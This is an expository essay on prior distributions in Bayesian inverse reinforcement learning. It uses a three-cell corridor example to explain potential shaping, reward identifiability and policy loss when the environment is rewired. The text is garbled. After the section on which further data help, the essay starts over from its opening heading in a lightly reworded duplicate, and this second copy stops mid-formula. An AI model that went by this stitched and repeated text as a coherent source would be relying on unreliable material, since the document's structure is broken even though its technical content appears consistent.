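# Priors over reward functions in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

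## Why inferring a reward from behaviour needs a prior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each situation by how good it is for the agent, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, someone observes the behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 1998, but related questions are older. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) recounts that Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by watching a controller that minimises it, and that economists took up similar questions about utility in the 1970s.

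Some researchers want the reward itself, for instance to model how animals or people learn. Others want a machine (the apprentice) to take over a task from the person or agent it has watched (the demonstrator). A reward function helps because the apprentice can use it to plan again when the surroundings change, which it cannot do with only a record of actions. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) list applications in robotics, autonomous driving and route-finding in Google Maps, and note that the systems that have reached real-world scale generally learn a single best-guess reward.

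Many different reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, a difficulty that Russell saw in 1998 and that a single guess hides. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) therefore infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of one answer. The method starts from a prior, the distribution held before seeing any behaviour, and uses the demonstrations to update it to a posterior. In most of statistics the prior matters less as data accumulate, but in IRL part of its influence never goes away, and that part can determine what the apprentice does in a new environment.

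### A corridor with two buttons

The usual setting for IRL is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function $R$. The observer usually knows all of these except $R$.

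A small MDP is enough to show the problem. A person drives a cart along a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, using two buttons, "left" and "right". Each press moves the cart one cell, unless an end wall blocks it, in which case the cart stays where it is. The driver earns a reward of 1 for every step that begins in cell 3, whichever button she presses, and 0 for every other step. The discount factor is 0.5.

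A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following it, starting in $s$. The optimal Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

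Staying in cell 3 forever is worth $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$. The most the driver can get from cell 2, one step away, is half of that, 1, and from cell 1 it is 0.5. Pressing "right" has the higher Q-value in every cell, by 0.25 in cell 1, 0.75 in cell 2 and 0.5 in cell 3.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Suppose first that the driver never errs and the observer sees her press "right" in every cell. What can he conclude? Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Their argument rests on the fact that a policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation from it improves matters, that is, when $Q^\pi(s,a) \le V^\pi(s)$ for every state and action. If the reward depends on the state alone, the immediate reward is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels. What remains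 is a comparison of expected values one step ahead, and those values are linear in the reward, since $V^\pi = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R$, where $T^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$. So the condition becomes a list of linear inequalities:

$$(T^\pi - T^a)(I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the corresponding inequalities for rewards that also depend on the action and call the set of solutions the reward optimality region.

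For the corridor, with unknown rewards $r_1, r_2, r_3$ for the three cells, the inequalities for "always press right" come to

$$r_2 + r_3 \ge 2r_1, \qquad 3r_3 \ge 2r_1 + r_2, \qquad r_3 \ge r_2.$$

The true reward $(0,0,1)$ satisfies these inequalities. So does $(-1,0,0)$, the reward of a driver who dislikes cell 1 and has no interest in cell 3. Any constant reward $(c,c,c)$ also satisfies them, with equality on every line, and the same is true in every MDP. If the reward is a constant $c$, every policy has value $c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. Multiplying this constant vector by $T^\pi - T^a$ gives zero, so the inequalities hold for every policy, and any behaviour is optimal for someone who has no preference between states.

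An algorithm that must return one reward therefore needs another criterion for choosing among the solutions. Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats the next-best alternative by the largest margin. Others preferred small rewards or maximized a different kind of margin. Choi and Kim show that several of these algorithms, though not originally described in terms of priors, amount to finding the most probable reward under a particular prior and a suitably chosen likelihood.

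### The Boltzmann likelihood and Bayes' rule

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and the mistakes turn out to be informative. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the demonstrator picks better actions more often, but not always:

$$P(a\mid s,R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

This is the Boltzmann likelihood, and the rationality coefficient $\beta$ (Ramachandran and Amir write $\alpha$) measures how reliable the demonstrator is. At $\beta = 0$ she presses buttons at random, and as $\beta$ grows she gets closer to always choosing the best one. With $\beta = 4$ the driver in the corridor presses "right" 73% of the time in cell 1, 95% in cell 2 and 88% in cell 3. She errs most often where the Q-values of the two actions are closest, so an observer can use the frequency of her errors to infer the size of each gap as well as its sign. A constant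 reward is no longer a plausible explanation, because it makes the Q-values equal and so predicts random choices. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) make the same point about a closely related model of noisy choice in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and complain that the constant-reward example has led people to think that rewards can never be recovered.

The model makes assumptions: that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward, that her policy does not drift over time, and that, given the reward, each choice is independent of the others. The probability of a set of demonstrations $D$ is then the product of the probabilities of the single choices, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior,

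$$p(R\mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid R)\,p(R)}{p(D)}.$$

Each evaluation of the likelihood calls for optimal Q-values, which is what makes the posterior expensive to compute.

Ramachandran and Amir also defined the two measures that most later work relies on. Reward error is the distance between the learned reward and the true one. Policy loss is the value, under the true reward, that the apprentice loses by following the learned policy instead of an optimal one, measured as the size of $V^*(R) - V^\pi(R)$ over all states. Reward error can be large even when policy loss is zero.

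### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. This is potential shaping. It works like a refundable deposit: the agent receives a payment on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Averaged over where the action leads, the new reward is

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\mid s,a\big] - \Phi(s).$$

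The effect on the optimal Q-values is simple. Try the guess $Q'(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ in the Bellman equation for $R'$. The right-hand side is

$$R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\Big].$$

The two terms in $\Phi(s')$ cancel and leave $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, which is the guess. Since the Bellman equation has only one solution, the guess is right. Shaping therefore subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from every Q-value in state $s$. In the Boltzmann likelihood, this puts the factor $\exp(-\beta\Phi(s))$ in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and the action probabilities are the same with or without shaping in every state and for every $\beta$.

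For the corridor, choose $\Phi$ equal to the driver's own optimal values, 0.5, 1 and 2. The resulting reward looks nothing like the original.

| Cell | Goal reward (either button) | Button reward, "left" | Button reward, "right" | Chance of pressing "right", both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | 95% |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 88% |

Under the goal reward, the driver wants to be in cell 3. Under the button reward, she dislikes pressing "left", somewhat more in the middle of the corridor than at the ends, and does not care where the cart is. This preference is odd but coherent, and the two drivers press the same buttons with the same frequencies however long they drive. The reward error between the two, measured as the sum of absolute differences over the six cell-and-button pairs, is 3.5, but the policy loss from mistaking one for the other is zero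 as long as the corridor stays the same.

Shaping is also the only freedom here. If two rewards on state-action pairs give the same Boltzmann probabilities at a known $\beta$, their Q-values can differ only by an amount that depends on the state, and running the Bellman equation backwards turns that difference into a potential. The freedom therefore amounts to one number per state, and it is convenient to split the reward accordingly. Let

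$$\phi(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s), \qquad \psi(s) = V^*(s).$$

The informed part $\phi$ measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. The uninformed part $\psi$ measures how good it is to be in each state. (Small $\phi$ is unrelated to the potential $\Phi$.) Together they determine the reward exactly, through $R(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \psi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(s')]$. Bajgar and colleagues rely on the same one-to-one link between optimal Q-values and expected rewards. The goal reward and the button reward share the same $\phi$, but $\psi$ is $(0.5, 1, 2)$ for the goal reward and $(0,0,0)$ for the button reward.

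The likelihood depends on $\phi$ alone, so $p(D\mid\phi,\psi) = p(D\mid\phi)$. What this does to the posterior takes two lines:

$$p(\psi\mid\phi,D) = \frac{p(D\mid\phi,\psi)\;p(\psi\mid\phi)}{p(D\mid\phi)}$$

$$\phantom{p(\psi\mid\phi,D)} = p(\psi\mid\phi).$$

Nothing in the proof refers to the amount of data. Beliefs about $\psi$ may still shift as demonstrations come in, because learning $\phi$ shifts them through whatever connection the prior made between the two. But once $\phi$ is known exactly, the distribution over $\psi$ is $p(\psi\mid\phi)$, and that was in the prior from the start. (If $\beta$ is unknown too, the demonstrations fix only the product $\beta\phi$, and the overall scale of the reward joins the uninformed part.)

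Suppose one observer gives the six reward values independent standard normal priors. The squared values sum to 2 for the goal reward and 0.875 for the button reward, so the button reward has about 1.75 times the prior density of the goal reward. This ratio is the same after a million demonstrations. A second observer considers only rewards that depend on the cell alone, and so gives the button reward zero probability. The two observers can watch the same driver indefinitely without coming any closer to agreeing on which of the two rewards the driver has.

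### When the environment changes

If the apprentice only has to drive in the same corridor, the disagreement doesn't matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) generalises this point by treating an ambiguity in the data as harmless for a given use if all the rewards consistent with the data lead to the same result in that use. This condition usually holds when the use is computing an optimal policy for the environment where the demonstrations took place.

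Suppose the wires are now swapped, so that "left" moves the cart to the right and "right" moves it to the left. An apprentice that has settled on the goal reward replans and presses "left" everywhere. An apprentice that has settled on the button reward keeps pressing "right", because doing so still carries no penalty, and the cart ends up against the wrong wall. If the goal reward was the true one, the second apprentice collects 0 instead of 0.5 starting from cell 1, 0 instead of 1 from cell 2, and 1 instead of 2 from cell 3. Its policy loss was zero in the old corridor but is 2.5 in the new one, and more demonstrations in the old corridor would not have reduced it.

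Potential shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment, a result that Skalse and colleagues credit to Ng and co-workers in 1999, but that result concerns rewards that depend on where the action leads. If the rewiring makes the cart land somewhere else, the term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ changes value to match, and shaping still preserves the optimal policies. The button reward depends only on the cell and the button, so its values still reflect the old landing places. After the rewiring it is no longer a shaped version of the goal reward, so the 1999 result no longer applies to it.

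Letting the reward depend on the landing cell does not solve the apprentice's problem, because it leaves even more of the reward undetermined. In the old corridor, pressing "left" in cell 2 never takes the cart to cell 3, so demonstrations there give no information about the reward for that transition. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of freedom S′-redistribution: one may change the rewards of the possible landing states in any way that keeps their average the same, and change the rewards of impossible transitions at will. Their transfer theorem shows that, for any target function of state and action, some reward fits the old data perfectly and has an expected value in the new environment equal to the target at every state-action pair where the transition probabilities have changed. Swapping the wires changes all six pairs in the corridor, so an observer with unlimited demonstrations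 from the old corridor, but no prior linking the landing cells to one another, would know nothing about what the driver wants in the new one.

### Rewards that depend on states alone

The obvious remedy is to allow fewer reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir made the reward a function of the state only, partly to avoid overfitting. Under this restriction, S′-redistribution is no longer possible, and shaping remains possible only where the added term is the same for every action, which requires $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a]$ not to depend on $a$.

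In the corridor, this requirement forces the potential to be the same in every cell. The buttons lead from cell 1 to cells 1 and 2, so $\Phi(1)$ must equal $\Phi(2)$. They lead from cell 2 to cells 1 and 3, so $\Phi(1)$ must equal $\Phi(3)$. A constant potential can only add the same constant to every reward. This leaves one free number instead of three, and it affects no decision in the old wiring or the new.

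Cao and colleagues prove the general result for a slightly different kind of demonstrator, described below. Two states are linked if, from some state, one action can lead to the first and a different action to the second. In a deterministic environment, or a random one with a sufficiently varied set of actions, demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. The condition fails if the corridor has a lobby in front of cell 1, from which both buttons lead into cell 1 and to which the cart never returns. No choice the driver makes affects whether she is in the lobby, so the reward there can be anything.

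Restricting the reward to states assumes that actions and landing states make no difference to the demonstrator, which, as Skalse and colleagues observe, may or may not be warranted. People do mind effort, and they have habits. The demonstrations allow a partial check. With a state-only reward, the immediate term cancels from each gap between Q-values, which leaves differences of values one step ahead. In the corridor, the gap in cell 2 must then equal the sum of the gaps in cells 1 and 3. The driver's gaps satisfy this rule, since 0.75 is 0.25 plus 0.5. If the observed frequencies had broken it, no state-only reward could have produced them; Cao and colleagues give the corresponding system of equations for MDPs in general. But the driver who dislikes "left" also satisfies the rule, so demonstrations can refute the assumption but never confirm it. The restriction is therefore itself a prior,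 one that gives zero probability to rewards that depend on actions or landing states, where other priors would give them a small probability.

### Which further data help

Three papers from 2021 and 2022 contain most of the theoretical results on identifiability. Two of them replace the Boltzmann demonstrator with an entropy-regularised one, who receives a bonus for randomising and takes her own future randomness into account when planning. The Boltzmann demonstrator instead evaluates each action as if she would act perfectly afterwards. This difference hardly affects what remains hidden about the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that either demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. An observer who sees only trajectories also cannot determine the rewards of transitions that can never be reached.

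Cao and colleagues give the full set of rewards behind an entropy-regularised policy $\pi$ in one formula. Choose any function $v$ of the states; then

$$R(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

is the one reward under which $\pi$ is optimal and $v$ is its value function, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the randomness bonus. They add a count that makes the result easy to believe. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards, while the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves $n$. In the corridor, six unknowns less three observed frequencies leave three.

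Cao and colleagues also show that the ambiguity can be resolved by observing two demonstrators who share a reward but face different transition probabilities or have different discount factors. Each demonstrator gives a formula like the one above with its own unknown $v$, and setting the two formulas equal produces $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. If the two settings differ enough for these equations to have only trivial solutions, the paper calls the pair value-distinguishing, and the reward is determined up to a constant. The corridor and its rewired twin are value-distinguishing, since solving the six equations by hand leaves only constant functions. An observer who watched the driver under both wirings could therefore tell whether she wants cell 3 or dislikes a button, without assuming that the reward depends only on the state. A second driver with a different discount factor would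 work equally well here, if we could establish independently that both drivers had the same reward.

In practice, much depends on how different the two environments are. Cao and colleagues point out that estimated policies always contain some error, and if the linear system is close to degenerate, small errors in the frequencies become large errors in the reward. A corridor in which the wires cross on one press in a thousand would satisfy the theorem but be almost useless for recovering the reward.

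Kim and colleagues gave another set of conditions under which behaviour identifies the reward, for deterministic environments with a fixed starting state and a finite horizon. In these environments, an entropy-regularised demonstrator follows each possible path with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so path frequencies determine path totals up to a constant. Recovering the rewards of single steps from these totals takes a sufficiently varied collection of paths. The condition can be stated using a graph whose points are the state-action pairs, with an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. If every point can be reached from every other, the step rewards are identifiable up to a constant at some long enough horizon exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. One loop of length 1 is enough,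 so Kim and colleagues advise a neuroscientist who studies mice in a maze to give the mouse the option of staying where it is. The corridor has such loops at both end walls, and a horizon of six steps satisfies their condition.

The last step of an episode explains why this result does not contradict the formula with its $n$ free numbers. On that step there is no future to consider, so the driver who wants cell 3 gets the same reward from either button and presses at random, while the driver who dislikes "left" still avoids it. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions, provided that the observer knows the reward at the end and that the actions differ enough in their effects. I think a more demanding requirement is that the demonstrator must plan for a definite final step, under a reward that does not change over time, and the observer must know which step that is. Few recordings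 of people at work are guaranteed to meet this requirement.

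## Why inferring a reward from behaviour needs a prior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each situation a number according to how good it is for the agent, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, someone observes the behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 1998, but related questions are older. Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by watching a controller that minimises it, and economists took up similar questions about utility in the 1970s (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*).

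Some researchers want the reward for its own sake, for instance to model how animals or people learn. Others want a machine (the apprentice) to take over a task from the person or agent it has watched (the demonstrator). A reward function lets the apprentice make a new plan when its surroundings change, which it cannot do with a record of actions alone. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) list applications in robotics, autonomous driving and route-finding in Google Maps, and note that systems that have reached real-world scale generally learn a single best-guess reward.

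Russell saw in 1998 that many different reward functions account for the same behaviour equally well, a difficulty that a single guess hides. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, responded by inferring a probability distribution over reward functions instead. Their method starts from a prior, which describes the observer's beliefs before seeing any behaviour, and uses the demonstrations to update it to a posterior. Part of the prior's influence never goes away in IRL, unlike in most of statistics, where the prior matters less as data accumulate. This remaining influence can determine what the apprentice does in a new environment.

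### A corridor with two buttons

IRL is usually set in a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function $R$. The observer usually knows all of these except $R$.

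A very small MDP can show the whole problem. A person drives a cart along a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, using two buttons, "left" and "right". Each press moves the cart one cell in that direction, or leaves it in place if a wall is in the way. The driver earns a reward of 1 for every step that begins in cell 3, whichever button she presses, and 0 for every other step. The discount factor is 0.5.

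A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following it, starting in $s$. The optimal Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

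Staying in cell 3 forever is worth $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$. The most the driver can get starting from cell 2, one step away, is half of that, 1, and from cell 1 it is 0.5. Pressing "right" is better in every cell, and its Q-value exceeds the other action's by 0.25 in cell 1, 0.75 in cell 2 and 0.5 in cell 3.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Suppose for now that the driver never errs and the observer sees her press "right" in every cell. What can he conclude? Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. A policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation from it improves matters, that is, when $Q^\pi(s,a) \le V^\pi(s)$ for every state and action. If the reward depends on the state alone, the immediate reward is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels. What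 remains is a comparison of expected values one step ahead, and those values are linear in the reward, since $V^\pi = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R$, where $T^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$. So the condition becomes a list of linear inequalities:

$$(T^\pi - T^a)(I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2011) give the corresponding inequalities for rewards that also depend on the action, and call the set of solutions the reward optimality region.

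For the corridor, with unknown rewards $r_1, r_2, r_3$ for the three cells, the inequalities for "always press right" come to

$$r_2 + r_3 \ge 2r_1, \qquad 3r_3 \ge 2r_1 + r_2, \qquad r_3 \ge r_2.$$

The true reward $(0,0,1)$ satisfies these inequalities. So does $(-1,0,0)$, the reward of a driver who dislikes cell 1 and has no interest in cell 3. Any constant reward $(c,c,c)$ also satisfies them, with equality on every line. If the reward is a constant $c$, every policy has value $c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, so the difference $T^\pi - T^a$ multiplies a constant vector and gives zero. The inequalities therefore hold for every policy in every MDP, which means that every policy is optimal under a constant reward.

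An algorithm that must return one reward therefore needs another criterion for choosing among the solutions. Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the observed policy beats the next-best alternative by the widest margin, and later algorithms used other criteria. Choi and Kim show that several of these algorithms are equivalent to finding the most probable reward under a particular prior and a suitably chosen likelihood.

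### The Boltzmann likelihood and Bayes' rule

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and the mistakes turn out to be informative. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the demonstrator picks better actions more often, but not always:

$$P(a\mid s,R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

This is the Boltzmann likelihood, and the rationality coefficient $\beta$ (they write $\alpha$) expresses how reliable the demonstrator is. She presses buttons at random when $\beta = 0$, and gets closer to always choosing the best one as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta = 4$, the driver in the corridor presses "right" 73% of the time in cell 1, 95% in cell 2 and 88% in cell 3. She errs more often where the Q-values are closer together, so an observer can use her error rates to learn the size of each gap as well as its sign. The constant reward no longer explains her behaviour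 well, because it makes the Q-values equal and so predicts random presses. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about a closely related model of noisy choice, and complain that the constant-reward example has misled people into thinking rewards can never be recovered.

The model assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward, that her policy does not drift over time, and that, given the reward, each choice is independent of the others. The probability of a set of demonstrations $D$ is then the product of the probabilities of the single choices, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior,

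$$p(R\mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid R)\,p(R)}{p(D)}.$$

Each evaluation of the likelihood calls for optimal Q-values, which is what makes the posterior expensive to compute.

Ramachandran and Amir also measured success in two ways. Reward error is the distance between the learned reward and the true one. Policy loss is the value, measured under the true reward $R$, that the apprentice loses by following the learned policy. It is calculated as the size of $V^*(R) - V^\pi(R)$ over all states. A learned reward can be far from the true one and still lead to a policy with zero policy loss.

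### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. This is potential shaping. It works like a refundable deposit: the agent receives a payment on entering a state and hands it back on leaving. Averaged over where the action leads, the new reward is

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\mid s,a\big] - \Phi(s).$$

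To see the effect on the optimal Q-values, try the guess $Q'(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ in the Bellman equation for $R'$. The right-hand side is

$$R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\Big].$$

The two terms in $\Phi(s')$ cancel and leave $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, which is the guess. Since the Bellman equation has only one solution, the guess is correct. Shaping therefore lowers every Q-value in a state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. In the Boltzmann likelihood, the factor $\exp(-\beta\Phi(s))$ then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and every action probability in every state is unchanged for any $\beta$.

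For the corridor, choose $\Phi$ equal to the driver's own optimal values, 0.5, 1 and 2. The resulting reward looks nothing like the original.

| Cell | Goal reward (either button) | Button reward, "left" | Button reward, "right" | Chance of pressing "right" under both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | 95% |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 88% |

Under the goal reward, the driver wants to be in cell 3. Under the button reward, she doesn't care where the cart is but dislikes pressing "left", more so in the middle of the corridor than at the ends. This preference is odd but coherent, and a driver with either reward presses the same buttons with the same frequencies. The reward error between the two, measured as the sum of absolute differences over the six cell-and-button pairs, is 3.5. Mistaking one for the other causes no policy loss as long as the corridor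 doesn't change.

Shaping is also the only freedom here. If two rewards on state-action pairs give the same Boltzmann probabilities at a known $\beta$, their Q-values can differ only by an amount that depends on the state, and running the Bellman equation backwards turns that difference into a potential. The freedom therefore amounts to one number per state, and it is convenient to split the reward accordingly. Let

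$$\phi(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s), \qquad \psi(s) = V^*(s).$$

The informed part $\phi$ (unrelated to the potential $\Phi$) measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. The uninformed part $\psi$ measures how good it is to be in each state. Together they determine the reward through $R(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \psi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(s')]$. Bajgar and colleagues rely on the same one-to-one link between optimal Q-values and expected rewards. The goal reward and the button reward have the same $\phi$, but $\psi$ is $(0.5, 1, 2)$ for the goal reward and $(0,0,0)$ for the button reward.

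The likelihood depends on $\phi$ alone, so $p(D\mid\phi,\psi) = p(D\mid\phi)$. The consequence for the posterior takes two lines:

$$p(\psi\mid\phi,D) = \frac{p(D\mid\phi,\psi)\;p(\psi\mid\phi)}{p(D\mid\phi)}$$

$$\phantom{p(\psi\mid\phi,D)} = p(\psi\mid\phi).$$

Nothing in the proof refers to the amount of data. Beliefs about $\psi$ may still shift as demonstrations come in, because learning $\phi$ shifts them through whatever connection the prior made between the two. But once the demonstrations have pinned $\phi$ down, the distribution over $\psi$ is $p(\psi\mid\phi)$, and that was in the prior from the start. (If the observer does not know $\beta$ either, the demonstrations fix only the product $\beta\phi$, and the overall scale of the reward joins the uninformed part.)

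Two observers with different priors can watch the same driver indefinitely without coming any closer to agreeing on whether the driver has the goal reward or the button reward. Suppose one observer gives the six rewards independent standard normal priors. The squared values sum to 2 for the goal reward and 0.875 for the button reward, so the button reward has about 1.75 times the prior density of the goal reward. This ratio is the same after a million demonstrations. The other observer considers only rewards that depend on the cell, and so gives the button reward zero probability.

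### When the environment changes

If the apprentice only ever has to drive in the same corridor, the disagreement does not matter. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalise this into a test. An ambiguity in the data is harmless for a given use if all the rewards compatible with the data give the same result in that use. Computing an optimal policy for the environment where the demonstrations took place usually passes this test.

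If an electrician swaps the wires, "left" moves the cart to the right and "right" moves it to the left. An apprentice with the goal reward replans and presses "left" everywhere. An apprentice with the button reward keeps pressing "right", because doing so still incurs no penalty, and the cart ends up against the wrong wall. If the goal reward was the true one, this apprentice collects 0 instead of 0.5 starting from cell 1, 0 instead of 1 from cell 2, and 1 instead of 2 from cell 3. Its policy loss was zero in the old corridor but is 2.5 in the new one, and more demonstrations in the old corridor would not have reduced it.

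Potential shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment, a result that Skalse and colleagues credit to Ng and co-workers in 1999. That result concerns rewards that depend on where the action leads. If rewiring makes the cart land somewhere else, the shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ changes value accordingly, and the optimal policies are still preserved. The button reward depends only on the cell and the button, with the old landing places built in. After the rewiring, it is no longer a shaped version of the goal reward, so it can change which policies are optimal.

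Letting the reward depend on the landing cell does not help the apprentice, because it makes the reward more ambiguous. In the old corridor, pressing "left" in cell 2 never takes the cart to cell 3, so no demonstration gives evidence about the reward for that transition. Skalse and colleagues call the general form of this freedom S′-redistribution: one may change the rewards of the possible landing states in any way that preserves their expected value, and may change the rewards of impossible transitions at will. By their theorem on transfer, for any target function of state and action, some reward fits the old data perfectly but has an expected value in the new environment equal to the target at every state-action pair whose transition probabilities have changed. Swapping the wires changes all six pairs in the corridor, so without a prior to link the rewards of different landings, the observer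 would know nothing about what the driver wants there, even with unlimited demonstrations.

### Rewards that depend on states alone

The obvious remedy is to allow fewer reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir made the reward a function of the state only, partly to avoid overfitting. This rules out S′-redistribution, and shaping remains possible only where $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a]$ does not depend on $a$, so that the added term is the same for every action.

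In the corridor, this requirement forces the potential to be the same in every cell. From cell 1 the buttons lead to cells 1 and 2, so $\Phi(1)$ must equal $\Phi(2)$. From cell 2 they lead to cells 1 and 3, so $\Phi(1)$ must equal $\Phi(3)$. The potential can therefore only add the same constant to every reward. This leaves one free number instead of three, and it affects no decision under either wiring.

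Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Two states are linked if different actions from some state can lead to each of them. In a deterministic environment, or a random one with a sufficiently varied set of actions, demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. The chains would not connect all the states if the corridor had a lobby in front of cell 1, from which both buttons led into cell 1 and to which the cart never returned. None of the driver's choices would affect her time in the lobby, so her behaviour would be consistent with any reward there.

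The restriction to state-only rewards may be false. It is a prior that gives zero probability to rewards that depend on the action or the state reached, where other priors might give them a small probability. Skalse and colleagues observe that this assumption may not be warranted, and people do mind effort and have habits. The demonstrations allow a partial check. With a state-only reward, the immediate term cancels from each gap between Q-values, leaving differences between values one step ahead. In the corridor, the gap in cell 2 must then equal the sum of the gaps in cells 1 and 3, as it does for the driver (0.75 = 0.25 + 0.5). If the observed frequencies had broken this rule, no state-only reward could have produced them; Cao and colleagues give the corresponding system of equations for MDPs in general. But a driver who dislikes "left" in the way the table describes also satisfies the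 rule, so behaviour can refute the assumption but not confirm it.

### Which further data help

Most exact theorems on identifiability concern a demonstrator who differs slightly from the Boltzmann one. An entropy-regularised demonstrator receives a bonus for randomising and accounts for her own future randomness when planning, whereas the Boltzmann demonstrator evaluates each action as if she would act optimally afterwards. This difference hardly affects what can be inferred about the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that either demonstrator's policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. If the observer sees trajectories rather than the policy, the rewards of transitions that the demonstrator can never reach are also undetermined.

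Cao and colleagues give the full set of rewards behind an entropy-regularised policy $\pi$ in one formula. Choose any function $v$ of the states; then

$$R(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

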